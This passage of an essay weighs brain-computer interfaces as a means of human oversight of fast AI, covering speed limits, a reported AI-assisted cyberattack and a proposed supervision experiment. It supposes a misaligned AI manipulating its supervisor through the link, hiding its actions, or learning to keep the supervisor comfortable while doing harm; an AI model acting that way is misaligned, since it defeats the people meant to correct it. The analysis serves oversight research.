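Computer engineers call this rule Amdahl's law. If thinking takes 60% of the time and the link makes everything else ten times as fast, the supervisor works about 1.6 times as fast. A link with no delay would raise this only to 1.7. To keep up with an AI that works 100 times as fast as a person, the supervisor would have to spend less than 1% of the time thinking, and would then be approving the AI's decisions without considering them.

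Other people can also build AI that has no human link. According to an Anthropic report summarised by the Cabinet Office, a group backed by the Chinese government used the company's coding agent in September 2025 for cyberattacks in which people did only 10–20% of the work. An attacker has no reason to slow such a system down by connecting it to someone's brain. Integration could protect the world only if everyone with powerful AI adopted it, and getting them all to agree to that would be about as hard as getting them to agree to limit dangerous AI directly.

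A link that can send signals into the brain could also create a new danger, because a misaligned AI or a hacker could use it to influence the person who is supposed to be in charge.

The best reply is that people don't need to match an AI's speed to control it. A company director sets goals and steps in when something looks wrong, without checking every email employees send. A brain interface could help with both tasks. It might detect doubt or discomfort before the person could put it into words, and an AI could learn what the person really wants from thousands of such reactions. Future implants might also speed up thinking as well as communication, which would reduce t itself.

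This is a reasonable research idea, and it needs far less bandwidth than full integration. But a person can already veto an action by pressing a button. The hard part is knowing when to press it, especially if the AI is hiding what it does. Discomfort helps only if the person has noticed the problem, and an AI that learns from brain signals might learn to keep its supervisor comfortable while it does something harmful.

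To compare the two methods, researchers could plant mistakes in an AI's work and ask two groups to supervise it, one using a brain interface and the other using a keyboard and a stop button. If the brain-interface group caught more of the mistakes, or caught them sooner, there would be some reason to call integration a safety technology. None of the results that JST and Hagita have listed for Goal 1 comes from such an experiment.
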